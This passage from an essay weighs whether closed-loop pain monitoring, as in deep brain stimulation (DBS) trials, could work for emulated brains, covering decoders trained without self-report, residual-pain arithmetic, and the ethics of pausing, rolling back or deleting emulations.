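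The same worry applies to stimulation, which also makes a brain work abnormally. But Bradley and Saad consider extending their test to people who have taken drugs or have devices in their brains. If that extension is sound, a DBS patient could be the human counterpart of an emulation under simulated DBS. The patient's report of whether her pain has gone would then be evidence about the emulation.

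### How far emulation has come

No human or mouse emulation exists. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists three requirements for building one: recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a digital model that combines them. Max Schons, who led the report, writes on its website that researchers have reconstructed insect brains and built prototype models. His co-author Philip Shiu simulated a fruit fly's brain from its wiring diagram.

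A mouse would be far harder. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons. Imaging alone would cost $200 million to $300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Manually checking the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

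The first emulations that might feel pain will therefore probably be of insects, if insects feel pain at all. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) argues that an accurate insect emulation might well have some form of consciousness, and that emulating insects is a chance to work out ethical rules before anyone emulates a person. But insects are an awkward place to start, because nearly everything researchers know about decoding pain comes from people and rats.

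The clinical record is relevant only to computer models that copy the brain's working parts. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons distinguishes emulations, which reproduce the structure that gave rise to a behaviour, from models that only imitate the behaviour. A chatbot can write "my arm hurts" without containing anything like an insula or a PAG, so a decoder from a patient would have no comparable activity to read.

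### What would be easier than in a patient

Much of the difficulty of closed-loop DBS comes from the skull, the electrodes and the battery. The UCSF team's first decoders had only 24 numbers per recording. In an emulation, the operator could read every variable in the model at every moment. There would be no electrodes to bruise the tissue, so relief from insertion could not be mistaken for relief from stimulation. The simulated pulses would not obscure the recording either, because the software would read the neurons' activity directly.

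The operator could also target cells more selectively than an electrode can. A real pulse affects every kind of cell nearby, but software could silence one cell type in the ACC without changing its neighbours, or make the output neurons of the PAG fire without stimulating the cells that control eye movement. If the change did harm, the operator could restore the earlier values. Doctors could not do this for the two Oxford patients who developed epilepsy, but the operator could return an emulation to a state saved before its first seizure.

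The largest advantage is that comparisons can be exact. Suppose the operator saves the emulation's state, makes two copies and turns on the intervention in one. Up to that moment the copies have had the same pain, mood and expectations. If the model's random numbers are also the same in both, any later difference comes from the intervention. Spontaneous changes in pain, regression to the mean and carry-over from an earlier treatment period would no longer confound the comparison. The comparison of closed-loop, replayed, continuous and sham stimulation, which would take 24 weeks in a patient, could run in four copies over three weeks of emulated time.

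A comparison like this could also settle whether it helps to respond to pain as it occurs, which the UCSF trial left open. But the copy given sham stimulation would spend three weeks in pain, and if the copy is conscious, that pain is as real as a patient's.

The operator can read only the variables the model contains. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how much enkephalin they release or how sensitive their opioid receptors are. If developers leave those details out, the emulation may still behave fairly normally while lacking part of the system that controls pain. It might then feel more pain than the original did, and a virtual opioid would have nothing to act on.

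### What would be no easier

Choosing a target would still be difficult. Surgeons have not found one that works reliably, and they disagree about whether to weaken the sensation or the distress it causes. An operator with access to every neuron in an emulation would have to resolve the same disagreement and choose among many more places to intervene. The operator could test targets quickly on copies of the emulation, but someone would still have to judge which copy was in less pain.

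Knowing which neural activity to read is similarly hard. At UCSF, pain ratings were scarce. Recording from more of the brain does not produce more ratings, and it did not clearly make the team's decoders more accurate. Extra variables can even make it harder to find the ones related to pain. If a test wrongly links one in every 1,000 unrelated neurons to pain, it will produce about 70,000 false positives in a mouse brain of 70 million neurons.

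An emulated human patient could presumably rate her pain, and researchers could train a decoder on her ratings, as they did at UCSF. Because the brain signals that predict pain well differ so much between patients, each emulated person would need a separate decoder. But a decoder trained on one copy should work on another copy of the same person, at least until their lives diverge.

Even then, the absence of an alarm would not prove that the pain had gone. As in patients, an intervention can suppress a biomarker without relieving pain. The risk is greater when the stated aim is to keep the emulation out of states that carry markers of suffering, because the easiest way to achieve that may be to remove the markers. Bradley and Saad point out that developers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is what users and regulators would see.

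Software that can alter any neuron in an emulation might make it say that it is comfortable when it isn't. It is hard to see how DBS could do this to a patient, although it can impair her speech. Suppose an automatic search tries a million small changes to the model and keeps the one that produces the lowest pain ratings. Some changes will relieve pain, but others will disturb the circuits that the emulation uses to notice its pain, remember it or choose a rating. The search can't distinguish these, because it measures only the ratings.

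Researchers could reduce the risk by restricting interventions to areas far from those involved in speech and memory, and by judging them on measures that were not used to find them. They could also remove the intervention later and ask the emulation what the previous hour had been like. If it recalls pain that it could not report at the time, the intervention only appeared to work. If it recalls no pain, the result is harder to interpret, because the intervention may also have blocked the memory.

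### Decoding pain without reports

An emulated mouse or fly could not rate its pain. Every decoder for humans described so far was trained on pain ratings, so researchers would need another way to label each recording "in pain" or "not in pain". The obvious substitutes are the emulation's behaviour, a decoder trained on the original animal, and the emulation's response to simulated painkillers.

A decoder could be trained on **behaviour**, which vets and researchers use to judge pain in real animals, but many of the standard tests measure reflexes. In the tail-flick test, for example, a researcher heats an animal's tail and times how long the animal takes to move it away. A guide from the US National Academies classes such tests mainly as measures of nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, which can happen without any experience of pain. A reflex can survive even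 when the spinal cord is disconnected from the brain. A decoder trained on tail flicks might learn to detect the reflex and so miss pain that comes without one, as neuropathic pain often does.

The New York rat experiments used a better test, in which the animals chose between two chambers. This choice requires more than a reflex, and it gives some evidence about lasting pain with no clear beginning. An emulated mouse could make the same choice if it had a realistic body and a virtual room to walk in. If the body were crude, though, the mouse might show no preference because it couldn't walk properly.

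Even real animals' behaviour can be a misleading guide to their pain. Mice and rats show less pain on standard tests when a man or just his scent is present, probably because stress dulls pain, so researchers are better off combining several measures. The National Academies guide warns that sedation doesn't relieve pain and may hide an animal's response to it. An emulation's operator could similarly hide pain without relieving it by turning down general activity in the model until the mouse lay still.

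**Training a decoder on the original animal** would avoid some of these difficulties. Before scanning a mouse's brain, researchers could implant electrodes and train the decoder on recordings from painful and painless periods. They would then calculate what the same electrodes would have recorded in the emulation and give the decoder that signal. Decoders trained on one person's chronic pain have failed on other people, but the emulation is supposed to be the same individual.

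Evidence from patients at UCSF is mildly encouraging, since their main brain rhythms stayed much the same after a change of electrodes. But a transferred decoder would also need those rhythms to rise and fall with pain as before, and the researchers did not test whether they did. The decoder would also repeat any mistake in the labels used to train it. If researchers had judged the real mouse's pain by its reflexes, the decoder would detect activity that goes with reflexes in the emulation too.

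A transferred decoder might also miss kinds of pain that the original brain never had. Losing the signals from a limb can itself lead to pain, and a brain emulated without a body, or with a poorly simulated one, would lose much more of its input than an amputee does. Nobody knows whether this would hurt. If it did, the pain might be constant from the start of the emulation, and a decoder trained on a healthy mouse with occasional paw pain might not recognise it.

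**Simulated painkillers** offer a test that doesn't depend on movement. If a signal rises when the emulated mouse has an injury and falls when it gets virtual morphine, the signal may have something to do with pain. Morphine also causes drowsiness and changes brain rhythms directly, so researchers would need a sedative that doesn't relieve pain as a control. In this invented example, two signals look the same until the mouse gets the sedative:

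| Condition | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Light touch | 10 | 10 |
| Injury | 40 | 40 |
| Injury with morphine | 15 | 15 |
| Injury with sedative | 38 | 14 |

Signal B probably tracks arousal, because it falls whenever the mouse is drowsy. Signal A is the better candidate. The case for it would be stronger if it also fell with gabapentin, which acts on different molecules from morphine, and if naloxone reversed morphine's effect but not gabapentin's. Copying the emulation would make these comparisons exact, since every condition could start from the same injured state.

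The test works only if the model includes the molecules on which the drugs act, which current wiring diagrams leave out. It also assumes that the drugs relieve the pain in question. Neuropathic pain often responds poorly to drugs, so a signal that stays high after morphine might reflect the pain that most needs treatment.

All three substitutes would be weaker for a fly than for a mouse. A mouse has an ACC and a PAG, and researchers know roughly what painkillers do to it. A fly's brain has no obvious equivalent of the regions that surgeons stimulate in people. A fly decoder would therefore rely almost entirely on behaviour, and flies may not feel pain.

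None of these substitutes for self-report is enough alone, but their errors are partly independent. It would be reasonable to act on a signal that rises with injury, predicts which chamber the mouse chooses, matches recordings from the original animal, and falls with two unrelated painkillers but not with a sedative. This evidence would still be weaker than what researchers have for Edward Mowery, who can tell them when his foot hurts.

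### Training on the pain to be prevented

A decoder has to learn from examples of pain. If a team wants 100 recordings of severe pain, each 30 seconds long, the emulation has to spend at least 50 minutes in severe pain before the monitor can protect it. To learn how an episode begins, builds up and ends, the team would need to let many episodes run in full.

Researchers can limit the suffering caused by training a decoder in several ways. They need to record every variable in the model only once, and any number of teams can then train decoders on the stored data without running the emulation again. They could also use recordings of pain that the original patient or animal has already experienced. Training on mild pain would cause less suffering, but the decoder might then fail to recognise severe pain. Brief pain is also a poor substitute for chronic pain, because a decoder for chronic pain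 often fails on heat pain, as it did in most of the UCSF patients.

Stored recordings can't show what an intervention would do, so testing one requires new runs. Testing 14 sites thoroughly in a patient would take 70 hours. Running 140 copies of the emulation at once would cut this to half an hour, but the copies together would still live through 70 hours, much of it in pain. Whether that is as bad as 70 hours for one person depends on how much each copy counts, a question *Replication Ethics* (2017) takes up for multiple emulations of a single brain. Someone who thinks identical experiences count only once might accept the first moments of such an experiment, when the copies are still identical, but this reasoning no longer applies after the interventions begin and the copies differ.

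When researchers can't measure an animal's pain, they treat it in advance. NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to replace and improve animal experiments, advises them to choose painkillers based on clinical experience with similar operations in the same species. Treating pain in advance would also suit an emulated mouse, and it would not require a decoder. If an experiment would hurt a real mouse, the operator could turn on a virtual painkiller before the experiment starts and leave it on until well after it ends.

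### How much pain would remain

A system for monitoring and suppressing pain can miss an episode, react late or relieve only part of the pain. Suppose an emulation has ten equally severe episodes of pain, each lasting 10 minutes. The monitor detects eight of them, each 30 seconds after it starts, and the intervention then removes 60% of the pain.

In each detected episode, the emulation feels full pain for half a minute. For the remaining 9.5 minutes, it feels 40% of the pain, which is equivalent to 3.8 minutes at full strength. That makes 4.3 minutes per episode, or 34.4 for all eight. The two missed episodes add 20 minutes. The total is 54.4 minutes, so about 54% of the pain remains. In general, the share remaining is

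1 − d × r × (1 − t/T)

where d is the share of episodes detected, r is the share of pain that the intervention removes, t is the delay and T is the length of an episode.

These figures are invented, but they are not pessimistic. The better of the New York detectors caught about 80% of heat pain in rats, and the more favourable account of the UCSF trial put the average fall in pain at about 60%. The table changes one or two of the figures at a time:

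| Monitor and intervention | Pain remaining |
|---|---|
| 80% detected after 30 seconds, 60% relief | 54.4% |
| Same, but detected after 1 second | 52.1% |
| Same as the first row, but all episodes detected | 43.0% |
| Same as the first row, but 90% relief | 31.6% |
| All episodes detected after 30 seconds, 90% relief | 14.5% |
| No monitor, 60% relief all the time | 40.0% |

Cutting the delay from 30 seconds to one second makes almost no difference, even though speed is software's main strength. Catching the missed episodes would help more, and a stronger intervention would help most. Delay matters only when episodes are short. If the same 100 minutes of pain came in one-minute episodes, a 30-second delay would leave 76% of the pain, and a one-second delay would leave 53%.

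The amount of pain that remains also depends on which episodes the monitor misses. If the two missed episodes are half as severe as the others, 49% of the total pain remains, compared with 62% if they are twice as severe. A decoder trained mostly on mild pain could well miss the more severe episodes.

In the last row of the table, the same intervention left on all the time works better than the monitored version because it never misses an episode or starts late. Closed-loop stimulation makes sense in patients partly because constant stimulation may drain the battery, cause side effects or lead to tolerance. An emulation has no battery, and its operator might be able to reverse tolerance by resetting whatever had adapted. The remaining reasons for a monitor are side effects and the usefulness of pain as a warning. If a weak intervention does little harm, an operator who wants to minimise pain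 should leave it on and use the monitor to detect when it isn't enough.

These delays are measured in emulated time, which may pass much faster than real time. By some estimates, emulations could run up to a million times faster than a brain. At even a thousand times normal speed, a one-minute delay in a human supervisor's response to an alarm would leave the emulation in pain for nearly 17 hours of emulated time. Software would have to respond first, or at least pause the emulation until someone could examine it.

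### Pausing, rolling back and deleting

An operator can pause an emulation by halting its computation completely, which no doctor can do to a living brain. The emulation presumably feels nothing until it resumes. The operator could take a week to choose a treatment, and the emulation would not notice the gap. But pausing alone does not remove the pain, because the emulation resumes in exactly the state in which it stopped, with the remaining nine and a half minutes of the episode still to come.

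Rolling back an emulation means replacing its current state with one saved earlier. If the operator restores a state from just before an episode of pain, the same pain is likely to happen again unless the operator also removes the cause, for instance by keeping a virtual hand away from a virtual stove. The emulation then has no memory of the episode, but it also loses anything good that happened after the save.

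In the example, suppose the operator rolls back as soon as the monitor detects an episode, and the second run is always free of pain. The two missed episodes contribute 20 minutes of pain, and the eight detected ones contribute half a minute each before the rollback, or 4 minutes. The total is 24 minutes if the pain that the operator has undone still counts, and 20 if it doesn't.

The simplest view is that an emulation's pain still counts after the emulation is restored from an earlier file. The emulation ran and the pain occurred, so restoring the file changes only what happens next. Similarly, if a patient woke during an operation, felt everything and then received a drug that erased the memory, the drug would spare her nightmares, but most people would still say that she had suffered and that the anaesthetist had failed her.

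The other answer starts from the person who continues after the rollback. She doesn't remember the episode, and it hasn't affected her body or her plans. It hasn't made her dread the next one or made her nervous system more sensitive. On this view, much of what is bad about pain is its effect on a person's life, and rollback removes that effect completely. Someone might go further and say that the discarded half-minute belongs to no continuing person, so nobody is left for whom it was bad.

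The further claim is hard to accept because it would allow an operator to torture an emulation for a year, provided the operator restored the old file afterwards. A thought experiment in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) also counts against it. In the imagined simulation, beings lose all experience during intense pain but later have false memories of it. If only the continuing life mattered, these beings would be as badly off as if they had suffered, and an emulation that suffered and was rolled back would be as well off as one that never had. Both conclusions seem wrong. It is more reasonable to say that rollback prevents the later effects of pain but not the pain that has already occurred, and so to count 24 minutes.

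The disagreement matters little when detection is fast. But if the monitor took five minutes to notice each episode, the totals would be 60 and 20 minutes. An operator who believed that rollback undoes pain would have little reason to build a faster monitor.

Repeated rollback can also lead an operator to accept a painful run that the monitor missed. An operator who doesn't know the cause of the pain might make random changes and rerun the episode until the alarm stays silent. Suppose half of the reruns are painful, the monitor catches 80% of those, and its errors are independent from run to run. Out of every ten reruns, on average, four set off the alarm, five are painless and one is painful but undetected. The operator accepts only runs without an alarm, so one accepted run in six contains a full undetected episode. This raises the expected total in the example from 24 minutes to 40, no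 better than leaving the intervention on all the time.

Rolling an emulation back to an earlier saved state may be useless for refractory chronic pain. If a patient had been in pain for ten years before her brain was scanned, even the earliest saved state would include the pain. Like the patients in the DBS trials, she would need a treatment that changes the brain she has.

Deleting the emulation would end its pain along with all its other experiences, and Sandberg doubts that this is permissible whenever it is convenient. MercatorNet quotes his argument that if ethics forbids "pulling the plug" on a human being, it forbids doing the same to that person's emulation. He thinks this prohibition could leave many emulated patients in need of support.

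If an operator deletes an emulation after a year of running but keeps the original file, the operator can start a person very like the deleted one, without that year. Some would call this a death and others a severe loss of memory. Rolling an emulation back to an earlier state causes a smaller loss of the same kind, so anyone who regards deletion as death has to say how much time a rollback can erase before it also counts as death. Losing thirty seconds seems harmless, but few people would agree to lose ten years.

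If a monitor detects severe pain and no intervention relieves it, the operator can pause the emulation and keep the file until someone finds a treatment. Unlike a patient with refractory pain, the emulation would not experience the wait, but the people who paused it might never restart it.
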